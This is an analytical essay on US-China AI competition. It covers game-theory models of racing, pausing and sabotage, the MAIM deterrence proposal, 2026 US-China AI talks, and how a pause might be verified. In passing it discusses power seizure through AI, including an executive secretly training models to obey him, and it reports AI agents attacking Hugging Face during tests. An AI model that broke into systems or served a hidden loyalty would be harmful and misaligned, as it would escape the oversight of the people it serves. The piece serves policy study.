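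The idea that one country will win assumes that both have the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways because of their limited resources and their government's priorities. Graylin thinks the United States is pursuing human-level general intelligence while China tries to spread good-enough AI through its economy and abroad. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten essay, similarly doubts that Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence, since they seem willing to let American models stay one or two years ahead.

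Some Chinese companies do want to reach general intelligence. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek wants to be a "driving force" in developing it, and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on the same goal. The government's priorities could change quickly if one of these companies got close. For now, though, the difference in aims makes it less likely that China would seize a decisive advantage on purpose.

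American companies also have a commercial interest in the race story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used it to argue for military contracts and against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". That interest doesn't make the warning false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before setting v close to 1.

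Anthropic, which wants a larger American lead, agrees with critics that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finishing line. It expects a continuing contest over who shapes the rules for AI, and would like a lead of 12 to 24 months. This position is less consistent with the idea that losing the lead would be a total loss. In a continuing contest, falling behind for a year would be damaging, but the United States could recover unless something like recursive self-improvement had made China's lead permanent. Graylin notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

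### The leader could abuse the same power

So far the calculation measures losses against an American-led future. But an AI system powerful enough to let China dominate the world would also let an American government or company do so. Among the groups that might use AI to seize power, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

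Democracies are partly protected from repression because it requires many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an illegal order. Amodei worries that AI would let a handful of people command a drone army or monitor the whole population without that cooperation. He also says that some democracies' legal safeguards are already eroding. An AI company has no army, but it may control large data centres, the best models and daily contact with tens of millions of users, whose opinions it could try to change.

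A company could also gain power because everyone else depended on it. If AI became good enough at hacking and fraud, governments would need equally good AI to defend against it, which they could normally buy from several suppliers. But if one company's lead grew quickly during recursive self-improvement, the only AI good enough to check its systems might be its own. An executive who had secretly trained those systems to obey him would then have enormous influence over the government that relied on them.

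The calculation can include this risk. Let a be the average share of the future's value that humanity would lose through abuse by an American leader, and measure v against a future without such abuse. What matters for the decision is then the additional loss under a Chinese lead,

(v − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose v is 0.6. If a is 0, the additional loss is 0.6, which is above the break-even value of 0.53, so racing is slightly better. If a is 0.2, the additional loss falls to 0.5, and slowing down is slightly better. The danger from an American leader can therefore change the answer even if it is smaller than the danger from a Chinese one. If the two were equally dangerous, the additional loss would be zero, and only r would matter.

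A wider gap could increase a, because rivals that are far behind can't restrain the leader. Several American companies at about the same level could restrain each other, but they would also be under more pressure to skip safety work. Reducing one danger can therefore increase the other.

To deal with abuse directly, Amodei wants democracies to ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own people, and to put autonomous weapons under strict oversight, perhaps by courts or legislatures as well as the executive. He also wants companies to promise publicly not to stockpile weapons privately or use their products to manipulate the public. Outsiders would have to check these promises, since a company could break them with a model nobody else had seen.

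Another safeguard would be to make companies sell access to any model they use internally, so that none could keep the most powerful systems to itself. But this would conflict with long waits before release, which give the developer months of exclusive use. A waiting period that also restricted internal use, like the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for some of its research, would reduce this advantage but not remove it, because the company could still use the new model for other work.

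## When do unequal rivals race, sabotage each other or hold back?

If each country fears what the other would do with a lead, both may develop AI faster than either would like. In some game-theory models, two rational countries race even though both expect to end up worse off, while in others they hold back without a treaty. The results depend mainly on whether one country's restraint makes a disaster less likely, and on how far apart the two countries are in capability.

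### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the AI race in this way. They assume that each country wants to maximise its security, which is

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. Alignment work slows the growth of capability, so a country that does more of it loses ground. Each country therefore cuts alignment to the lowest level it can, which is below the level that would be best for the world.

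This conclusion follows almost automatically because the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster. The gap between the countries also makes no difference, because an extra unit of capability adds the same amount of security whether a country is far ahead or far behind.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country racing against a careful rival gains 2 points and the rival loses 2, while neither gains an advantage if both make the same choice. Each country that races also adds a risk of disaster, which takes 1 point from both countries. A country that races alone therefore ends up with 1 point and its careful rival with −3. If both race, each gets −2, and if both are careful, each gets 0. Racing is better against a careful rival (1 instead of 0) and against a racing one (−2 instead of −3), so both race, even though both would do better if both were careful.

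Now suppose that one country racing creates a danger that takes 3 points from each country, and that the second country racing takes only 1 more from each. A country that races against a careful rival now gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both are careful. But if its rival races, it gets −4 by racing and −5 by being careful. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma.

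A trust dilemma is easier to escape, because neither country wants to cheat on a rival that is holding back. In the example, a country should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful too. Katzke and Futerman expect the required confidence to be fairly low for superintelligence, because a race would be so dangerous.

### When would each side prefer a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel and six colleagues, includes both kinds of dilemma and lets the rivals be unequal. Two countries choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause until they can build it safely. The outcome depends on four quantities:

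- **The leader's advantage, Δ,** combines computing power, research progress and wealth. It is 0 if the two countries are equal.
- **Uncertainty, σ,** determines how often the weaker country wins.
- **The winner's prize, W,** is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the loser does as well as the winner.
- **The cost of a disaster, C,** is the harm each country would suffer, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely.

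If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

A country that races while the other pauses gets a boost of 0.15 units of Δ. If it then wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Even after a pause, one country still reaches superintelligence first, but a winner that paused never causes a disaster.

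In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two countries always wins, so σ measures luck, although they describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

A country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (rival's chance) − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (rival's chance) − 1

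B is the boost divided by σ, and the rival's chance is its chance of winning when both make the same choice. With a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) and little luck (σ = 0.1), which is one of the paper's cases, B is 1.5. The two thresholds are then about 5.2 and 19.7 times the rival's chance, minus 1. They give the following outcomes for different gaps:

| Gap, Δ | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
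|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

With a gap of 0.2 and a disaster three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), the follower races and the leader pauses. If both paused, the follower would win 12% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.12. Racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning to 38%. Winning this way is worth only 0.4 on average (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), but the follower's expected payoff still rises to 0.15. The leader expects 0.45 if it pauses while the follower races, and 0.30 if it races too. With C = 4, racing would be worth only 0.09 to the follower, and both would pause.

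As the gap grows, it becomes easier to persuade the leader to hold back and harder to persuade the follower. The leader would probably win anyway, so racing adds little to its chance of winning and a good deal to its risk. The follower expects to lose if it holds back, so it gives up little by gambling. Racing increases a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two are equal, but increases the follower's chance only from 5% to 18% if the gap is 0.3. The second increase is smaller in percentage points, but it more than triples the follower's chance.

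A gap also changes how much each side has to trust the other. With C = 3 and no gap, each country should pause if it sees at least a 48% chance that its rival will. With a gap of 0.1, that threshold falls to 17% for the leader and rises to 86% for the follower. A small American lead would therefore mean that China needed much more reassurance than the United States before pausing, even if neither country wanted to cheat.

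A wide capability gap can make a disaster less likely even if it prevents a full moratorium. If both countries race, the chance of a disaster is 15%. If only the follower races, it is 5.7% with a gap of 0.2 and 2.7% with a gap of 0.3, because the follower seldom wins. But these figures apply only if the loser gives up. If the follower released its system even after losing, with the same 15% chance of a disaster, the leader's caution would not make a disaster less likely unless the leader's AI could contain the follower's.

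Sharing the benefits makes a moratorium easier. With a gap of 0.2, the follower joins a pause only if C is at least 3.6. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, a C of 2.2 would be enough. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a share of the benefits would have this effect if China believed the offer. A larger role for luck also makes a moratorium easier, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. If σ doubled to 0.2, the follower would join at a C of 1.6.

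Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because experts, voters and governments are taking the danger more seriously, which raises the perceived C. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence is mostly open letters, American polls and safety summits, and it reveals little about how Chinese leaders would weigh a disaster against losing the race. The model assumes that both countries use the same C. If Chinese leaders used a lower one, it would be even harder to persuade China, already the more reluctant side, to accept a moratorium.

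### Pacing without a treaty

Countries can watch each other and change their choices in response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this for two companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen and permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means both companies advance at the speed of safety research, which removes the danger.

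In one of the paper's examples, safety research advances at half the maximum speed. A company's profit grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's. If both companies race instead of pacing, each gains an extra half unit of capability per period, so its profit grows faster by 0.5 (½ × (2 − 1)). If the risk of disaster per period is lower than 0.5, racing together is worth it, and neither company can rely on the other to pace.

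When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, the companies may race or pace. Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down if the other will always race. When the risk is above 1, a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the risk outweighs what half a unit of capability adds to its own profit (½ × 2).

In the middle range, the companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other exceeds the safe speed. Suppose the risk while racing is constant at 0.9. With the discount rate in the illustration, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company and racing 0.34. If its rival responds at once, a company that starts racing gets 0.34 instead of 0.40, so it has no reason to start.

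A delay between building a model and releasing it weakens this threat, because a cheater can build a lasting lead unseen. With the same numbers, cheating is worth 0.38 if the delay is 0.3 periods and 0.40 if it is about 0.6. With any longer delay, cheating is worth more than pacing. The length of a period is arbitrary, so we can't convert the 0.6 into months. If the risk is high enough (at least 1 in this illustration), the companies can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

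This result creates a problem for some of the safety measures discussed earlier. If American companies hold finished models for months to test them, Chinese developers will know less about American progress. A pause meant to make AI safer could then look like a chance to race in secret. Embedded evaluators would help because they could report internal progress before a model's release, but China would have to trust their reports.

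The paper covers companies that start out unequal in less detail. In the pattern of restraint it describes, the leader keeps to the safe speed while the follower races until they are level, and then both keep to it. The leader accepts this only if it expects the follower to slow down at that point. In an example with a small lead, waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader if the follower keeps racing after catching up, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing at once. Many American politicians would probably reject an arrangement that required American developers to give up their lead before China had to slow down.

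*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, treats stopping as permanent. Two equal companies always stop at some point if each can see immediately when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress. Each knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too. If each would learn of the other's stopping only after a very long delay, the first to stop would fall behind for a long time, so both may go on racing until a disaster is certain. The same happens if each company thinks it fairly likely that its rival is irrational and will never stop.

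Faster detection can make things worse, up to a point. If a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. The problem disappears again once detection is fast enough.

### Racing towards an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, two equal rivals are close to being able to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deploying it costs I. With probability π it works safely and is worth V to whoever deploys first, and otherwise both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the second side gets none of the prize, the expected payoffs are

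going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 80%, I is 1 and D is 20. Going first is better than going second if V is above 1.25, but better than nobody deploying only if V is above 6.25. Between these two values, each side hurries to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody deployed, because it expects the other to do the same. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If D doubles to 40, the upper limit rises to 11.25 but the lower one stays at 1.25, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring either side.

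A worse disaster does encourage restraint in the moratorium model. The two results differ because Tan's players can't prevent a disaster by waiting. If one waits, the other deploys a system just as dangerous. Tan defends this assumption by saying he is describing a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to continue.

The assumption of equal rivals matters most here. Suppose the leader thinks its rival will deploy with probability ρ if the leader waits. The disaster then cancels out only if ρ is 100%, and going first is better only if

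πV − I > (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D

With V = 3 and the other numbers as before, the leader deploys only if ρ is above 65%. A follower that is years away from a comparable system has a ρ close to zero, so a leader that knew this would wait. Tan accepts this when he discusses monitoring, saying that if the leader can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can ignore the competition and consider only whether its own system is safe enough. A seven-month gap may not be long enough for this.

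The rivals may also differ in how careful they are, or think they are. If a side believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first has the extra benefit of preventing the rival's more dangerous release. With D = 20, that benefit is worth 2, which is more than the cost of deploying, so this side would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Greater fear of a disaster gives it a stronger reason to hurry. American developers who think Chinese ones are reckless could reason this way.

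Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A regulator could require a developer to post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. No regulator can impose this on both the United States and China, but the two countries could agree to share the prize. With D = 20 and the other numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 44% of the prize for the winner to wait as long as would be best for both. That is a lot to concede for a leader almost certain to win, although it might give up a smaller share to keep the follower from gambling.

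### When a wide gap makes the follower desperate

A secure lead gives the leader time, but the follower may gamble rather than accept its position, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Tan describes a similar danger in the final stage of a race. A follower that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system at once, since it has nothing to gain by waiting. Better information can therefore reassure the leader for years but lead the follower to deploy an unsafe system when the leader is close to succeeding.

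The follower could also attack. Unlike a reckless release, an attack doesn't require the follower to have good AI. A country two years behind can still cut a power line or fire a missile at a data centre.

Governments have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In both cases the aim was to keep the leading side ahead, whereas a follower in AI would be motivated by fear that it would soon be unable to defend itself.

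### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang's newspaper advertisement about the AI race had appeared two months earlier. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

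They argue that a country has two reasons to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and go as far as destroying data centres. If every country expects this response, none will try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The three authors believe this situation already largely exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

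To keep deterrence stable, they want countries to say in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities and to let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also want measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and more American chipmaking.

MAIM's threat of sabotage could make restraint more stable between unequal rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the punishment for cheating is that the other side races. A follower that is far behind can't deter the leader much by threatening to race, especially if it is already going as fast as it can. Sabotage gives the follower a stronger threat. It also gives the leader a way to stop a reckless follower from releasing a dangerous system.

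Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept deterrence as an alternative to racing but prefer enforceable agreements. They consider deterrence temporary, and think it could be unstable partly because developers can protect themselves against hackers and spies, which leaves rivals only more violent kinds of sabotage.

Suppose the follower would lose 100 if the leader gained a decisive advantage (all numbers here are invented). A cyberattack has a 50% chance of preventing this, but the follower would lose 20 from retaliation and the risk of war. The attack is worthwhile if the follower thinks the leader has more than a 40% chance of gaining the advantage (20 / (0.5 × 100)). Better security then cuts the attack's chance of success to 20%, and it is no longer worthwhile. A missile attack would still have an 80% chance of success, but the follower would lose 60, so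 it would launch one only if it put the leader's chance of gaining the advantage above 75%, which may happen as the gap widens. Better security has made an attack less likely, but much more dangerous if it comes.

A wide gap could also make covert sabotage one-sided. The country with the better AI for hacking would find it easier to disrupt its rival's training runs and protect its own. The lagging country would then have to resort to missiles sooner or accept that it had no credible threat.

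Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other is doing and which step would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and often in secret, so a country might attack too early or notice the danger too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects are problems with no neat technical solution. A country could also mistake a failed training run for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

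Finally, MAIM deters open bids for dominance better than it deters carelessness. A developer that releases a misaligned system by mistake isn't seeking dominance, so its rival may see no reason to attack until the system has already caused harm.

### Which results still hold for unequal rivals?

| Source | Rivals | What can produce restraint | Effect of a wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | Equal or unequal | Nothing in the model | None |
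| Roussel and colleagues | Equal or unequal | Fear of a disaster | Leader pauses more readily, follower less |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Mostly equal | Threat of future racing | Leader has more to give up before both pace |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Equal | Seeing the rival stop | Not modelled |
| Tan | Equal | Liability or a shared prize | Leader can wait, follower may gamble |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Great powers | Threat of sabotage | Not modelled |

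The claim that a worse disaster deters nobody depends most heavily on the rivals being equally capable, because it holds only if the other side is ready to create the same danger at once. If the leader is far enough ahead, its caution can postpone or prevent a disaster, so the size of the disaster matters to it again. This supports the idea that a weaker rival makes the leader safer, but only until the follower can build a comparable system.

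Mutual pacing depends on equality for a different reason. Two equal rivals have the same amount to lose from a renewed race, so each can deter the other by threatening one. When the gap is wide, the leader has less to fear from that threat and more to lose by waiting for the follower to catch up. The follower is being asked to accept second place for good, so it will want something in return, such as a share of the benefits or a credible promise that the leader won't use its AI to dominate.

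Being able to see what a rival is doing probably still helps when rivals are unequal, though not always. It can reassure a leader that its rival is far behind, and let a follower confirm that the leader has slowed down. But the follower can also learn that it is about to lose.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is closer to the present situation because it models a restraint agreement with a follower that can catch up. But it sets the course of the follower's research and safety work in advance, whereas a real follower would choose how fast to catch up partly in response to the terms it was offered. It also doesn't cover an agreement that the countries renew or renegotiate many times.

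Most of these models, like the 2013 race model, include only the danger from the winner or the most advanced system, so they leave out a follower's misaligned release. In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, the risk doesn't depend on how far the second-best system is behind the best.

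## What could the United States and China agree to, and could they verify it?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on how capable its systems may become. A mutual limit could leave both better off, but each would need to find out in time if the other broke it.

### What the two governments have agreed

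During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet announcing both commitments. According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports both commitments but still calls the technology artificial intelligence.

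The fact sheet doesn't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first round in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Officials then prepared the next round through the same trade channel. Using this channel gives the talks senior leadership, but a trade dispute could disrupt them, and the two countries' trade truce has a deadline in January.

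On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, but warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had agreed on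 human control only over the use of nuclear weapons.

The new promise is hard to rely on. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise also covers only military uses of AI, so it would not stop a developer from releasing a misaligned system.

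On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The two governments had also promised another round of their dialogue in November, on the 27th according to the Taiwanese report. It is unclear whether officials met that day or what they agreed.

### How far is each government willing to go?

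Trump's guardrails probably don't include a slowdown. In Shenzhen he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also said people had to be careful with it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That objection doesn't rule out an agreement between two governments, which would not need a global body. But Kratsios gave no sign of wanting limits on American developers.

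Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control and guard against its risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Both countries could accept that goal without slowing their AI development.

Chip controls are a larger source of disagreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its new rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Beijing has also attacked Amodei's call for tighter restrictions, as KPBS reported. A joint slowdown will look less attractive to China if the United States uses it to widen its lead. Washington could offer looser controls in return for limits it can verify, but it would give up part of its lead.

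Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. His reason, quoted by VOA, is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan thinks the American lead helps, because Trump's confidence in it gives him more room to approve talks. But Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

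If both are right, a larger US lead might make talks easier, because Washington would feel safer and Beijing would have less hope of overtaking it. But without that hope, Beijing might also demand more in return for an agreement.

Even modest agreements can progress slowly. The two countries' armed forces have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements within the American government have held it up, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

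### Possible agreements, from easiest to hardest

| Agreement | What each side would have to observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | The notice and any traces of the incident | The sender may not know what happened, or may lie |
| Shared testing methods | The other side's methods, and its test records if it relies on the results | Developers can use models internally without testing them |
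| Limits on particular training | Large training runs and what they are for | Permitted work can look like forbidden work |
| Joint slowdown | Total computing for research, and progress on unreleased models | Better methods can replace extra computing |
| Moratorium | Whether anyone is training more capable models at all | One hidden project can break it |

**Incident notices** require the least trust. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for passing reports to each other, and technical staff to handle them. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

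Notifying the other government of an accident could keep it from being mistaken for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, doubts that either government currently has a way to reassure the other if AI agents get into sensitive infrastructure. But a government could call a deliberate attack an accident. It could share the agents' records to support its account, but that might reveal how its systems work.

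A government can't report an accident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI did not stop its July tests until days after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had entered a Chinese network instead, the victims might have discovered the attack before anyone in Washington could explain it.

**Shared testing methods** would help both countries find dangerous models before release. Officials could exchange them without opening their laboratories, though they would still have to keep some test questions private. Relying on each other's results would be harder. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it themselves, but Chinese officials can't do the same with a closed American model. Mutual testing would therefore require more new access from American companies than from Chinese ones.

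The two governments could go further and agree on what developers must do before releasing a system. Gilad Abiri proposes this as the next topic for the dialogue in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Each government could enforce the requirements at home, and the requirements could lower the chance of a misaligned release (m) on both sides. But if they applied only to public releases, they would not cover systems that companies use internally.

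The United States and China could **limit training** by banning training runs above a certain size, or by making companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. Inspectors could check a run's size more easily than its purpose. For instance, a ban on training AI to attack software would be hard to enforce because defenders need similar skills to find and fix flaws.

Some of these limits could backfire if only the leader adopted them. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper by the economist Li Gan, models a period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. One rule requires the leader to do its research with a model that is some months old. If only the leader's AI is counted, the rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But with a follower racing at full speed, it raises the global chance from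 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but they show how a rule that makes American AI safer could still increase the total risk.

**A joint slowdown** would require the two countries to agree on how fast each may advance AI. Officials could limit the computing power developers use for research, but a company with better methods would still advance faster. Checking actual progress would require testing unreleased models, which companies guard most closely.

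**A moratorium** is politically harder but has a simpler rule, since any large run to train a more capable model would break it. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a developer was going 10% too fast. However, a cheater would gain more, because it would advance while its rival stood still. Gan describes Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

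### How could each side check?

Under Plan A, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers train models only in computer clusters that the inspectors have audited.

Counting chips gives an upper limit on how much training a country can do. The count is most reliable for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory, and less reliable for chips already in use. Inspectors who counted only declared chips inside China would also miss the rented and smuggled ones that Chinese developers use. Even a complete count would not show what the chips were being used for.

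Inspectors could learn more by visiting data centres. They could compare the number of chips with the declaration, check electricity use and ask for records of large jobs. But the same chips can serve customers, do safety research or train a more capable model. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers in both cases. A country could also hide a smaller site or divide the work among several sites.

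Special hardware or software on chips could log how much work each chip did and which other chips it worked with. Inspectors would compare the logs with the developer's account, which could reveal a large undeclared run without giving inspectors the model's weights. But this would work only on chips that had such logging, and only if their owners couldn't disable it or falsify its records. Each country would also have to trust the logging on the other's chips.

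Whistleblowers might expose a project that inspectors didn't know about. A large secret programme would need engineers, managers and data-centre staff, any of whom could report it. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but an employee in either country who passed secrets to a foreign government would probably risk prosecution. If nobody came forward, that would be only weak evidence of compliance, and a report might arrive too late.

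Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could test unreleased models and watch how staff use them. They are better placed than the other observers to see a slowdown or an improvement in methods. But they would see only what their host showed them and could miss a separate military project. Each government would also worry that the other's evaluators were spies.

The methods would work better together. A whistleblower could tell inspectors which building to visit, and chip records could show them which training run to ask about. But the more inspectors see, the more they can reveal about a country's weaknesses or its best techniques. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. His model includes only the resources used for monitoring, so it may understate the drawbacks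 of verification.

### Why a breach becomes harder to stop

Finding a breach is useful only if the other country still has time to respond. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. It slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn from the leader.

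A simplified version of the model shows how this works. If u is the amount of progress the follower gets from the leader for each unit it makes itself, then

time to catch up = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With u = 3.9, the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader and takes 12 months to catch up, twice the six-month lead. If it got no help from the leader, it would need only six months.

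Suppose both countries pause their work on more capable models but continue safety research. Their computing power still doubles every six months, because companies keep installing chips for other purposes. In the model, four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast, so the speed of a country's own research doubles every year. The later a follower starts cheating, the less time it therefore needs to catch up, even though neither country's models have improved before then.

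A year into the pause, the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up with the leader, down from 12 at the start. If it begins cheating then and inspectors take ten months to detect it, the follower will already have overtaken the leader. Ten months would have been fast enough when the pause began.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the countries would be willing to pay for. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply (before paying for monitoring), 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0. With a chance P of getting caught, cheating is worth

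3.2 − 2.2P

Cheating stops being worthwhile when P is about 32%. To keep P that high as the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find breaches faster, and monitoring costs more:

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
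| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement is worth keeping only while the last column is above 1.0, the value of racing. It falls below that after 18.9 months. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would not sign if it cost twice as much. If a country needs two months to restart development after discovering a breach, the agreement can last only 10.9 months.

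These results describe when cheating stops being worthwhile, but a country could still be cheated at that point. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring either country would pay for, the chance of catching a follower that cheated at the start would be only 49%. To raise that chance to 90%, the leader would have to spend more than three times what the whole agreement is worth to it.

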